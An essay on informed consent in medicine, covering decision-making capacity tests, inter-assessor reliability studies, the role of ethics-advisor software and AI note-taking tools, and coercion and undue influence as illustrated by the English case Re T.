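# Division of responsibility between clinicians and decision-support tools for assessing patient capacity and coercion

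## What valid consent requires and which tools bear on it

Informed consent is the rule that clinicians may not treat an adult who can decide for herself unless she agrees. She may refuse even treatment that would save her life. Her consent or refusal is fully valid only if it meets certain conditions, and the clinician at the bedside usually has to judge whether it does. Software now plays some part in that judgement, from programs that advise on ethical dilemmas to transcription tools that write up the conversation.

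Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid him to take medicines. His infection will probably kill him without the drug, which is almost certain to cure it. Forcing the drug on him is not an option, so his clinician can either accept the refusal as final or try again to change his mind. Anderson and colleagues hold that the clinician should accept it, because the decision concerns the man's own body and a competent adult's fully autonomous decision binds the clinician even when she thinks it is a bad one.

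That answer comes easily because the description of the case includes what is hard to establish, that the man is competent and that the belief is settled and his own. On a ward, the clinician has to find out whether he realises that he will probably die, whether fever has clouded his thinking, and whether the relative beside the bed has been threatening him. It is an open question how much of that inquiry software can support or take over, and who is responsible for the outcome.

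### The three conditions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid when the person has enough information, has the capacity to decide and chooses voluntarily. Consent came to dominate clinical practice only during the twentieth century, whereas the advice to physicians in the Hippocratic text the entry quotes was to conceal most things from the patient.

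The information condition requires that the patient know what the clinician proposes, what it is likely to do and what will probably happen without it. Legal systems differ on whether the clinician must disclose what her profession customarily discloses, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from the professional standard.

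Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Clinicians judge it by whether the patient can understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to their own situation, reason about the options and communicate a choice. They apply a threshold to these abilities, and patients above it make the decision themselves.

A choice is voluntary when neither another person nor an overpowering inner state controls it. Coercion makes a choice involuntary through a credible threat of harm. Undue influence can also make a choice involuntary, by overpowering the person's will without a threat.

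An unwise choice can still meet all of these conditions. The BMA, the professional association of British doctors, quotes Lord Donaldson's statement in the English case *Re T* (1992) that an adult with mental capacity may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". A refusal that will kill the patient therefore does not prove that a condition is unmet, but it gives the clinician good reason to check.

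Anderson and colleagues use a slightly different list, and the difference matters for the software they built. They assume the patient is competent, then ask whether his decision rests on sufficient understanding and is free enough of external and internal constraints. External constraints include pressure from others and a lack of money. Internal constraints include pain, the effects of medication, irrational fear and values that will probably change. Capacity is in practice a threshold, whereas freedom from constraint comes in degrees, so a man in severe pain may have capacity and still make a choice that is less than fully autonomous. He keeps his right to refuse, but the clinician now has a reason to talk to him again, which makes it difficult to choose between accepting his refusal and trying again.

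### What follows when a condition fails

If the patient lacks information, the remedy is to explain again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that a doctor who discovers a misunderstanding about a crucial risk should make some effort to correct it, even if her first explanation was good.

If a patient lacks capacity, someone else has to decide. The BMA notes that in British practice this is ordinarily the health professional in overall charge of his care, unless he has appointed another person to act for him. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) set out the usual order of authority in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. A valid and applicable advance directive, written while the patient still had capacity, comes first. If there isn't one, a surrogate tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. The decision depends on which option is expected to give the best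 clinical result only if nobody knows his wishes. So if the man with the infection had written a directive refusing all medicines on religious grounds and then become delirious, his refusal would normally stand.

A coerced decision is not the patient's own, and the BMA advises clinicians not to respect it, but coercion is hard to detect. The BMA's example is a young woman who comes to her doctor with her partner to ask for a termination of pregnancy. A doctor who suspects pressure should spend time with her alone. Unlike a patient who lacks capacity, she still has the authority to decide, and the doctor's task is to free her from the pressure so that she can.

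A failed condition also affects a refusal differently from an agreement. A clinician may not treat on the basis of an invalid agreement, but a refusal that rests on a mistake does not necessarily permit her to treat either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient with capacity who refuses a safe, urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding that there is no time to correct. Under current practice, clinicians still may not strap him to the bed and operate. Some philosophers disagree. Julian Savulescu has argued in somewhat similar cases that forced treatment overrides a "mere desire" and not a rational one, and Joel Feinberg held that the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary.

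The most common defence of informed consent is that it respects autonomy. Current practice fits awkwardly with this defence, because a decision that rests on a factual error is not autonomous. One reply is that a person keeps the final say over his own body whether or not he is well informed. In practice, the clinician's mistakes therefore have very different consequences. If she wrongly concludes that the man with the infection has misunderstood his prognosis, he has to sit through another conversation, but if she wrongly concludes that he lacks capacity, he may no longer be allowed to make the decision.

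### The four principles

An ethics advisor is a program that takes the features of a clinical case and recommends an ethical course of action. The two best-documented examples, MedEthEx and METHAD, are both based on *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. The book's four principles are respect for autonomy (honouring patients' own choices), beneficence (promoting their welfare), non-maleficence (not inflicting harm) and justice (distributing care fairly).

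Each principle states what the British philosopher W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, which a person should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides it in the circumstances. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is a real obligation, but the duty to help somebody who collapses in the street on the way there overrides it. No fixed ranking of duties settles every conflict in advance.

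In the antibiotic case, beneficence and non-maleficence both favour trying again, because the man will probably die without the drug. Respect for autonomy favours accepting his refusal, but how strongly depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The clinician has to judge this by considering his understanding, his state of mind and the pressures on him, so her judgement helps to determine how much weight respect for autonomy carries. If he had refused out of panic about swallowing pills, his prognosis would be the same, but the right course might well be the opposite.

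Ross offered no method for resolving such conflicts beyond intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing by declaring that the duty on their side was the weightiest. They set out to use machine learning to derive a decision procedure from cases on which ethicists already agree. Meier and colleagues, who built METHAD, chose the four principles partly for convenience, because the same factors recur across many types of case and programmers can translate them into numbers. They concede that some ethicists think morality is more than applying principles, and that reasoning from precedent cases or from patients' own stories will suit some problems better.

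Both teams left out justice. The refusal dilemma that MedEthEx addresses did not require it, and Meier and colleagues found no agreed theory of fair distribution that they could encode. Anderson and colleagues do, however, count a lack of funds among the external constraints on a patient's choice, so on their account a patient who refuses treatment because he cannot pay for it has made a less than fully autonomous decision.

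### Four kinds of tool

The tools that bear on consent differ in what they do with the judgement about capacity and voluntariness.

Some tools require the clinician to supply a judgement about the patient's autonomy, called an input judgement. MedEthEx, the advisor that Anderson and colleagues designed for cases like the antibiotic refusal, takes this judgement as given and uses it to work out a recommendation.

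Other systems make the judgement themselves. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on written summaries of people whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. For each person, the models had to choose one of several forms of guardianship or supervision, or none. Legal capacity here means a person's general standing to manage their own affairs. It is broader than the capacity to make a single treatment decision, such as whether to take an antibiotic, and a finding about one does not settle the other.

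There is a larger commercial market for tools that record or summarise the evidence. Social care staff at Newcastle City Council use Magic Notes to record their conversations with residents and draft a transcript and summary for them to correct. Its supplier, Beam, also sells templates for more consequential documents. Beam's *Service Definition Document* (2026) lists templates for best-interests assessments, which concern people who cannot decide for themselves, and for assessments under the English safeguards on depriving such people of their liberty. Heidi, which makes note-taking software for clinicians, offers *Mental Capacity Assessment*, a form for the capacity test in the UK's Mental Capacity Act 2005, with an option to fill it in automatically.

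Finally, a tool may conduct the conversation with the patient. The nearest example in use is Beam Talk, a voice agent for social care intake that answers residents' calls, asks screening questions and passes urgent risks to human staff. It does not handle consent to treatment. A system that explained an operation and checked whether the patient understood it would do the same kind of work with much more at stake.

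This classification is based on what a tool does, which the underlying technology does not reliably indicate. Magic Notes produces its summaries with a language model from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT was among the systems that Aydogan and colleagues asked to judge capacity. One product can also do two of these jobs, as Beam Talk does when it questions a caller and then summarises the call. Recording and judging are the hardest jobs to keep separate. If the man with the infection says "fine, I get it" and the draft note reads "patient understands the risks of refusal", the software has made part of the capacity judgement, and a busy clinician may not notice.

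### Supplying the judgement, deciding and answering for it

The common question of whether the clinician or the machine is "responsible" combines three separate ones: who judges capacity and voluntariness, who makes the decision, and who answers for it afterwards.

Hospitals separated these roles long before they had such software. A physician who is unsure about the man with the infection may ask a psychiatrist to judge his capacity, but the physician decides whether to accept the refusal. If they get it wrong, both may have to account for what they did, and the hospital may have to pay damages even though its managers never met the patient. Under the more formal Turkish procedure, a board of three specialists gives a medical opinion, and the court alone determines legal capacity. Having a language model draft that opinion would change the source of the medical judgement but not the court's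 authority.

"The decision" can refer to two things, because the patient decides whether to take the antibiotic and the clinician decides whether to treat his answer as final. The tools bear on the clinician's decision, but an error in that decision can override the patient's choice.

With MedEthEx, the clinician judges the patient's autonomy and decides whether to follow the advice, so the software contributes only the recommendation. Anderson and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it leaves ethical decisions with human beings. But the program cannot independently check the clinician's reading of the patient, so if she mistakes terror for religious conviction, the recommendation will reflect her mistake. The roles are nearly reversed when a voice agent holds the conversation. A staff member still reviews the summary and may still decide what to do, but she did not hear the conversation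 herself.

Newcastle City Council's published record on Magic Notes states that staff keep "full responsibility" for reviewing, interpreting and acting on its output. This makes clear who must account for a decision, but much less clear who supplied the judgement. A practitioner who sat through the conversation can compare the draft with her own memory, while a colleague who opens the file some weeks later may have only the wording that the model generated and the practitioner left unchanged. An organisation can make either of them answerable by policy. Whether she deserves blame depends partly on whether she was in a position to judge well, even where the law would hold her or her employer liable regardless.

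## Decision-making capacity and how reliably clinicians judge it

Most American hospitals judge capacity by a scheme that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso published in 1988. According to *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making* (Appel, 2024), the psychiatrist Loren Roth and two colleagues found in 1977 that five different standards were in use. One required the patient's choice to lead to a reasonable outcome, which made it easy for doctors to treat a patient's disagreement as incompetence. Under Appelbaum and Grisso's scheme, clinicians assess how the patient arrives at a choice by looking for four abilities. A deficiency in any one of them may be enough for a finding of incapacity.

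| Ability | What the patient must be able to do | How the man with the infection might fail | Nearest part of the English test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp what the treatment is, its risks and benefits, and the likely outcomes | After several explanations he still thinks the antibiotic is a sleeping pill | Understand |
| Appreciation | Recognise that this information applies to him | He agrees that antibiotics cure infections like his, but says a magical force field protects him | Use or weigh |
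| Reasoning | Compare the options and reach a conclusion that follows from his own premises | He wants above all to live, accepts that only the drug is likely to save him, and refuses it "in order to live" | Use or weigh |
| Communication | Express a choice that lasts long enough for staff to act on it | He accepts and refuses by turns every few minutes | Communicate |

Appel gives the example of the force field to warn that a clinician may never hear of such a belief unless she asks the patient directly about his own case.

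In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person is unable to make a decision if he cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. The Act lists retention separately, whereas a clinician using the American scheme would probably say that a patient who forgets everything at once has failed to understand. The Act does not list appreciation, so an English assessor would usually consider the force field under using or weighing.

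Understanding is the easiest of these abilities to test and to mistake for the others. In *‘Gosh, this job is so hard!’*, Brown (2026) interviewed six experienced social workers in north-west England about assessing capacity. One described a man whose consultants were satisfied that he could decide about dialysis because he knew the risks and knew he could die. A social worker who visited him agreed that he could repeat all of this, but when she asked him about it, he became very upset, and she found that he did not want to die.

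### One decision at one time

Clinicians presume that an adult has capacity unless there is good evidence otherwise, and disagreeing with the doctor is not such evidence. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity assessments* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023) adds that refusing to cooperate with the assessment should not automatically count against a patient either.

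Capacity is specific to each decision because decisions differ in difficulty. A patient may be able to reason about when to go home but not about whether further treatment is worth its burdens. A small change in the options can also create a new decision. One of Brown's interviewees had assessed a man's capacity to choose a particular place to live, then learned that another place had become available and went back to see him.

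Appelbaum and Grisso noted that capacity can also fluctuate with the underlying illness, fatigue, medication or an upsetting event just before the assessment. Clinicians should therefore repeat the assessment where they can, and look for ways to restore capacity before they take a decision away from the patient. They may not take advantage of these fluctuations, however. Appel gives the case of a patient who has capacity and declines emergency dialysis. Without it, waste products will build up in his blood and confuse him, but his doctor may not wait until he loses capacity and then override his refusal.

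### Turning degrees into yes or no

All four abilities come in degrees. A patient can understand an operation vaguely, fairly well or as well as the surgeon does. The authority to decide is harder to divide, because the man's refusal either settles whether he gets the antibiotic or it doesn't. Clinicians therefore have to set a threshold for each ability, and the definitions don't include one.

Where the cut-off for capacity is set affects many people. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* reports a study of consent to research that set the cut-off in two ways. With a cut-off based on the scores of healthy comparison subjects, 31 people with Alzheimer's disease (84%) fell short on at least one ability. With one based on expert judgement, 23 (62%) did. The choice of method therefore decided whether eight people had the standing to consent,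 although their performance was the same.

### Whether riskier choices demand more ability

Many clinicians and philosophers raise the threshold for capacity as the stakes rise. The ethicist James Drane proposed such a sliding scale in the 1980s. His most lenient standard covers decisions that are not dangerous and are clearly in the patient's interest. The intermediate standard applies when the diagnosis is doubtful or the treatment is riskier, and it requires the patient to understand the risks and outcomes of each option and decide on that basis. The strictest standard applies to choices that look very dangerous and that both professionals and the public would consider irrational. The man with the infection would face the most lenient standard if he accepted the antibiotic and the strictest if he refused it.

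The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accepted this asymmetry. In their view, a patient may be competent to agree to a low-risk, life-saving appendectomy but not to refuse it, because a poor decision to refuse would have much worse consequences.

Charles Culver and Bernard Gert objected that Drane had confused competence with rationality. They held that a finding about competence does not by itself settle whether doctors may overrule a patient. Mark Wicclair objected more narrowly that a stronger reason to make sure a patient has capacity is not a reason to require more capacity. If a patient understood his situation moderately well, Wicclair would have the doctor spend an hour confirming this instead of five minutes, but would then let the patient refuse. On Buchanan and Brock's view, the doctor could still find that he lacks capacity, even if the hour confirmed everything he appeared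 to understand.

Appel reports that hospitals now use Drane's idea mainly to decide how closely to examine a choice, which is close to Wicclair's position. Fogal and Schwan interpret current practice differently in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, pointing to guidance from American professional bodies that endorses a variable threshold, and to a video experiment by Scott Kim and colleagues in which the risks and benefits of a patient's situation clearly influenced experienced assessors. Both accounts may be right, since a doctor who examines a dangerous refusal more closely will also find more problems with it.

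### The argument for dropping capacity

Fogal and Schwan think that the sliding scale shows a fault in the whole concept of capacity. They imagine two 40-year-old patients, Hansel and Gretel, who both have moderate paranoia and mania. Each has an infected toe that doctors want to amputate, and each refuses, partly out of paranoid distrust of the medical team. They have identical abilities and face equally complex choices. But Hansel has other serious illnesses, and another episode of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat one in Gretel.

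Fogal and Schwan believe the doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal. The sliding scale gives this result by classifying Hansel as lacking capacity and Gretel as having it. But their minds do not differ in any relevant way, and higher stakes do not make a decision less self-governed. A verdict that depends on the stakes is therefore not simply a measure of autonomy.

If Hansel's decision is as autonomous as Gretel's, the doctors are overruling him for his own good. Fogal and Schwan accept that this kind of paternalism is sometimes right, but they object to presenting it as a finding about his mind. The doctors also cannot justify overruling him by saying he lacks capacity. They reached that finding by weighing his autonomy against his welfare, so it only restates their conclusion.

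In their view, a fixed threshold would not solve the problem. If it were low enough to let Gretel decide, Hansel would be free to make a choice that will probably kill him. If it were high enough to protect Hansel, doctors would overrule Gretel over a treatable infection. They propose a validated, graded measure of autonomy alone. Clinicians would openly weigh the result against the patient's welfare and values, the harms of treating him, and fairness. Above some high level of autonomy, which most adults would reach, the patient's decision would stand whatever the stakes.

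One worry is that patients would lose a safeguard. Fogal and Schwan answer that a doctor could write down her reasons for accepting or overruling a refusal, with help from a psychiatrist or ethicist if necessary, without using the word "capacity". Written reasons don't seem enough to replace the safeguard. At present, a doctor who wants to overrule a frightening refusal must first show that the patient lacks a necessary ability. With open weighing, she could concede that his abilities are fairly good and still conclude that his life matters more. Their upper threshold would protect most adults from this, but clinicians would still have to make a yes-or-no judgment about whether each patient met it.

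A better reply extends Wicclair's point. Fogal and Schwan stipulate that Hansel and Gretel have the same abilities, but a doctor at the bedside never knows this. Suppose she thinks each is 70% likely to meet a fixed threshold. If she wrongly accepts Gretel's refusal, Gretel gets a treatable infection, but the same mistake with Hansel will probably kill him. She can reasonably require stronger evidence of capacity before accepting Hansel's refusal, while applying the same definition of capacity to both. Capacity then remains a fact about the patient, and the difference in required evidence explains most of the intuition behind the sliding scale.

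The reply has limits. Concern for Hansel's welfare still affects how much proof the doctor requires, and she should say so. The reply also doesn't help if she is certain about both patients' abilities, since she must then treat them alike. But doctors are rarely that certain about patients near the threshold, so the reply covers most of the cases in which the sliding scale makes a difference.

Schwan's earlier paper, *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* (2021), gives a reason to keep some threshold. Schwan separates two things that people mean by respecting autonomy: letting a person control what is his to control, and making sure that what happens to him fits his deepest commitments. When a patient has capacity, the two usually recommend the same course, because someone who understands and reasons well is likely to choose in line with what he cares about. Schwan concludes that capacity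 is a useful signal but a poor basis for excluding patients, since those without it may still have commitments and a claim to control that deserve weight. This is a good argument against ignoring a patient who fails the test, but it does not show that hospitals could manage without one. Fogal and Schwan also leave the law aside, and an English hospital could not abandon the statutory test on philosophical grounds.

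### How often clinicians agree

If capacity is a fact about the patient, two competent assessors should usually agree. *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (Marson et al., 1997) tested this with 29 people who had mild Alzheimer's and 16 healthy older people. Five physicians experienced in assessing dementia separately watched a video of each person's standardised interview and judged the person competent or incompetent. According to *Performing capacity evaluations*, a clinical review, agreement in a five-physician study of this design was no better than chance. People with mild Alzheimer's are hard to judge because many are near the threshold for capacity, but they are also the patients for whom clinicians most need a reliable method.

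Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005) reported better results in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*. They approached 127 people newly admitted to three acute wards at the Maudsley Hospital in London, and 55 completed the study. Two researchers interviewed each patient separately, one to seven days apart, about the patient's main psychiatric drug. Both used an ordinary clinical interview and the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a structured interview built on the four abilities. Each then recorded a yes-or-no judgement of capacity.

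They agreed on 91% of patients. Some of that agreement would have occurred by luck, so Cairns and colleagues reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two interviewers judged 24 and 25 of the 55 patients to lack capacity. Random judgments at those rates would agree about 51% of the time, and the interviewers agreed 91% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore roughly (0.91 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or 0.82.

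Three consultant psychiatrists and a consultant psychologist also judged the patients from transcripts of the MacCAT-T interviews. When they had only the first interviewer's transcripts, their mean kappa was 0.60, and one pair's was just 0.32. With the second interviewer's transcripts, they also received summaries of about 200 words covering the reason for admission, the psychiatric history and any risk of harm. The mean rose to 0.84, and the same pair's kappa rose to 0.85. Practice on the first batch may explain part of the improvement, but the results still suggest that a transcript can omit much of what an assessor needs. This matters for any software that receives only a record of the conversation.

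Agreement with ward staff was weaker. When the researchers asked a member of the ward team, usually a nurse, to judge patients' capacity, the mean kappa was 0.51. The high figures therefore come from trained interviewers using the same method, and routine practice is often less systematic. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, a study of English hospital records, reports that clinicians documented the proper legal criteria in fewer than 15% of assessments. Otherwise, they usually recorded an arbitrary criterion or none. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, a 2024 study, five experts from different specialties using clinical judgement alone varied widely in whom they considered competent.

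The Maudsley panel met afterwards to find out why its members had disagreed. They had differed mainly over appreciation and reasoning. Some accepted a patient's reasoning as adequate if it was good at some point in the interview and fitted the final decision, while others took anything more than trivial inconsistency as a sign of incapacity. They divided in the same way over patients who recognised that they were ill at one moment and denied it the next. Members had often noticed the same things about a patient but disagreed about how much inconsistency was too much. They found the sliding scale helpful, but after discussing it they still could not agree about two of the 55 patients.

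Not everyone regards such disagreement as error. One of Brown's social workers thought that two assessors could properly reach different conclusions about the same person, depending on how each viewed risk, and that this was probably a good thing. Brown doubts that agreement between assessors is a useful measure if every assessment is unique and depends on the relationship between the two people. Her interviewees gave good reasons for valuing that relationship, since people are more open with someone they trust, and an assessor who knows a person's expressions can tell when that person is tired. One assessor may therefore learn more than another, but this doesn't justify a difference that remains when both have the same information, because a patient's right to refuse treatment would then depend on which assessor was on duty.

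### Missed incapacity and unwarranted doubt

Two assessors can agree about a patient's capacity and both be wrong. *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) pooled 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness. About 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity, compared with 2.8% of healthy older people, and clinicians recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked it. When clinicians did find incapacity, they were usually right. They did so about 7.9 times as often in patients who lacked capacity as in patients who had it.

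If these figures held on a ward of 100 inpatients, 26 would lack capacity. Clinicians would recognise about 11 of them and miss 15, and would wrongly find incapacity in about four of the other 74. The pooled estimates are too imprecise for the exact numbers to matter much, but the pattern fits the presumption of capacity, which leads clinicians to accept most patients' decisions without a formal assessment. They may never see a reason to check the capacity of a patient who agrees to everything.

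Many cases are easy to judge. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* describes a study of patients within 72 hours of their admission to a university hospital's general medical ward, of whom 52 (26.7%) lacked capacity. This was obvious in 38 of them, who were unconscious or had severe cognitive impairment. Identifying the other 14 required a psychiatrist's assessment, and a screening tool would help most with patients like these.

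Clinicians may also doubt the capacity of the wrong patients. The Maudsley panel suspected that it had leaned towards finding capacity in patients who made the "correct" decision and accepted treatment. MacIntyre and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hermann and colleagues as evidence that physicians' personal values shape their judgements of capacity. Institutional pressure may also affect these judgements. One of Brown's social workers recalled arguing alone against a team that wanted a man "discharged yesterday", and Brown cites earlier research in which staff felt pushed to find that patients lacked capacity.

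The best evidence on race concerns who gets assessed. Appel cites a 2023 study by William Garrett and colleagues of 181 requests for a psychiatrist to assess capacity at a large urban US hospital. Black patients made up 43% of requests but only 18% of admissions, while White patients made up 28% of requests and 53% of admissions. Hispanic patients were also somewhat over-represented, at 26% of requests and 21% of admissions.

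These comparisons with all admissions did not adjust for how ill the patients were or why they had been admitted, so they cannot show how much of the gap was due to bias. When psychiatrists reached a verdict, their likelihood of finding incapacity did not differ by race. If doctors had been questioning Black patients' capacity on weaker grounds, we might expect psychiatrists to have cleared more of them. But there were only 130 verdicts, and the psychiatrists may have shared any bias of the doctors who requested the assessments. Whatever the cause, the burden of being assessed fell unequally. Only 67 of the 181 requests led to a finding of incapacity followed by a change in treatment. Appel argues that assessment can itself harm patients by stigmatising them and damaging their trust in the people treating them.

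### What structured instruments improve

In the Maudsley study, the MacCAT-T took about 20 minutes. The interviewer collected the patient's diagnosis, symptoms and recommended treatment from the notes and the clinical team. She then explained these to the patient, along with the benefits and risks of taking the drug and of going without it, and scored his answers for each ability. The main advantage of this procedure is that an interviewer who follows it covers every ability, including whether the patient believes the information applies to him.

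The scores were less stable than the final judgments. Between the two interviews, kappa was 0.71 for appreciation, 0.65 for understanding, 0.54 for reasoning and 0.33 for expressing a choice, compared with 0.82 for the overall yes-or-no judgment. Cairns and colleagues attribute the difference to the clinical interview, which let the assessors take the patient's circumstances into account. The instrument does not determine how much inconsistency is tolerable or whether a patient's distrust of his doctors is a delusion or a reasonable response to how they have treated him. In harder cases, panel members wanted to ask more questions and see the patient again. In one case they could not tell whether a patient's odd phrasing came from his illness or from speaking English as a second language.

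The interview can also disadvantage the patient. Some people who plainly had capacity found it demeaning to repeat information back, and others had to concentrate so hard that the interview may have tested their memory more than their understanding. Earlier studies found that a written information sheet could significantly improve some patients' capacity. In *Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients*, Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) tested 30 people with early Alzheimer's and 30 healthy controls with both the standard MacCAT-T and a modified version that used visual aids. The two groups differed significantly in understanding on the standard version.

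Sessums and colleagues recommend a shorter instrument, the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, which is free and comes with training. On the imagined ward of 100, their estimates imply that it would identify about 21 of the 26 patients without capacity, compared with the 11 that clinicians notice unaided. It would also wrongly flag about seven of the other 74, compared with four. Because of these false alarms, a clinician should treat a poor result as a reason to look further. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a general test of cognition scored out of 30, is a poor substitute. Scores below 20 make incapacity more likely and scores above 24 make it less likely, but scores in between barely change the likelihood.

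### Scoring a tool without an independent standard

There is no test for capacity comparable to a blood culture, which can show that a doctor's diagnosis of infection was wrong. Cairns and colleagues therefore claimed only that their assessors agreed, and said that they could not establish whether the verdicts were correct. The gold standard in the review by Sessums and colleagues was, as NEJM Clinician explains, an evaluation by a forensic or expert psychiatrist, so the incapacity that clinicians "missed" was incapacity that an expert had found. Investigators in *Project DECIDE II*, a new German dementia trial, likewise plan to compare care managers' judgements of capacity with those of physicians and psychotherapists who are recognised experts.

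Any tool that judges capacity has to be scored against human judgments, so its accuracy is its rate of agreement with a particular panel of experts. If the panel judged inconsistent reasoning strictly, a tool that judged it leniently would appear inaccurate. When the experts disagree, there is no answer to score against. A developer who drops those cases will report higher accuracy, but will have excluded the patients about whom clinicians most need help.

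A tool trained on experts' capacity judgments will also reproduce the standards and biases behind them. If the experts set a higher threshold for capacity when a refusal was dangerous, the tool will too, and its output will combine a description of the patient with a view about how much risk he should be allowed to take. If the experts were more willing to find capacity in patients who accepted treatment, the tool will be too, and it will appear accurate because it agrees with them.

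Some parts of the assessment are less uncertain than others. A second person can check from a recording whether the man with the infection can say, ten minutes after an explanation, that he will probably die without the antibiotic. A tool could be tested on that without asking a panel to judge his capacity. Someone must still judge whether his distrust of the doctors leaves him able to weigh that fact, and the Maudsley experts sometimes disagreed on that question even when they had read the same transcript.

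## Coercion, undue influence and internal constraint

Suppose the man with the infection can explain his illness, knows he will probably die without the antibiotic, and gives the same answer whenever anyone asks. He has capacity, but his brother, whose house he lives in, has threatened to throw him out if he takes the drug. Now suppose instead that he is delirious and pushes the pills away because he thinks they are insects. He has had no visitors and nobody is pressuring him, but he lacks the capacity to decide.

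An assessor who tested only the four abilities would accept the first refusal, although it is really the brother's.

### Ways of controlling a choice

DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, sort influences by what they change. Threats and offers change a person's options, or at least appear to. Deception, manipulation and persuasion change how the person sees those options. DeGrazia and Millum also count direct physical force as coercion, as when staff hold a patient down.

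| Influence or condition | How it works | The man with the infection | Usual effect on his answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Honest use of reasons | A nurse goes through his chances with and without the drug, and he changes his mind | None, his answer stands |
| Manipulation | Works on a desire that he would not, on reflection, think a good enough reason | His doctor sighs and says his refusal has hurt her | Disputed |
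| Deception | Makes him believe something false | A doctor tells him the antibiotic is a vitamin | Invalid if the fact matters to his choice |
| Undue influence | Overbears his will without a threat | His mother talks at him all night until he gives in | Invalid |
| Coercion | Credible threat of harm | His brother threatens to evict him | Invalid |
| Internal constraint | A state of his own makes the choice less autonomous | He panics at the thought of swallowing pills | Still his decision if he has capacity, but a reason to talk again |
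| Incapacity | He lacks an ability the decision requires | He thinks the pills are insects | Somebody else decides |

These categories do not rank influences by strength. DeGrazia and Millum point out that a threat to spill water on someone's shoes is easy to dismiss, while few parents could refuse an offer to pay for their child's chemotherapy. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the person worse off than some baseline, so the choice of baseline matters. A robber who says "your money or your life" and a surgeon who says "this operation or your life" both present death as the alternative. The surgeon is not threatening her patient, because she did not create the danger and is offering a way out of it.

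DeGrazia and Millum judge whether a proposal is coercive by comparing it with what the patient ought to have, rather than with what would have happened anyway. The latter comparison fails for a pharmacist in a public hospital who will not hand over a medicine without a bribe. The pharmacist is plainly coercing the patient, even though the patient is no worse off than if they had never met. On this view, calling something coercion is partly a claim about what people owe each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers require a threat of serious harm for coercion, whereas clinicians would treat consent as invalid after a threat of even slight pain.

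The law of undue influence developed around wills. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), the judge told the jury that a person making a will "may be led but not driven". Relatives could appeal to affection, gratitude or pity, but they could not overpower the person's volition "without convincing the judgment". That phrase is still a good way to tell undue influence from persuasion. In an 1886 case, another judge said that a dying person may be so weak that merely talking to him will make him agree to anything for the sake of quiet. He called this coercion, although it involves no threat, so the word has a broader meaning in old cases than here.

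### A refusal after a relative's visit

Both rulings appear in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Re T* (1992), still the best-known English case on pressure and medical refusal. Miss T was 34 weeks pregnant when she had a road accident. Four days later she was in hospital with severe pneumonia, in pain, short of breath and on pethidine, an opioid. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined the faith, which forbids blood transfusion.

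On the Sunday afternoon, after some time alone with her mother, Miss T told a nurse that she did not want a blood transfusion, though nobody had suggested one. That night she was alone with her mother again in the ambulance to the maternity unit. Soon afterwards she repeated the refusal and signed a form that nobody had explained to her. Her baby was stillborn and she went into intensive care, where the consultant would have given her blood at once if she had not refused it. Her father and her boyfriend went to court.

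The judges agreed that doctors could lawfully transfuse her, but they disagreed about why. Mr Justice Ward, who heard the witnesses, found that she had capacity and that her mother's influence, though real, had not destroyed her will. He held the transfusion lawful because she had never refused blood in an emergency where nothing else would do. Staff had assured her that she was unlikely to need blood, and a doctor had wrongly led her to think that other solutions could replace it.

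In the Court of Appeal, Lord Donaldson thought the evidence would have justified a finding that the patient lacked capacity. He said that even if she had capacity, her mother's influence was enough to invalidate the refusal. Butler-Sloss let Ward's finding on capacity stand but could not reconcile his conclusion about influence with the facts he had found. She held that capacity and genuine choice are separate questions that overlap in practice, because a patient weakened by illness may give in to pressure that she would have resisted when well.

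Lord Donaldson asked whether the patient means what she says, or is "merely saying it for a quiet life", to satisfy someone else, or because she can no longer think for herself. He accepted strong persuasion as long as the decision remained hers. He told doctors to consider the patient's strength to resist, which pain, tiredness and depression all reduce, and who is persuading her. A parent or spouse may have unusual power over her, especially when using religious arguments. The third judge, Staughton, doubted that any precise test was possible. He said that every decision follows from some influence, and that influence is undue when it leads a patient to depart from her own wishes "to an extent that the law regards as undue". This definition is circular. Donaldson's two considerations are more useful on a ward because staff can partly observe both.

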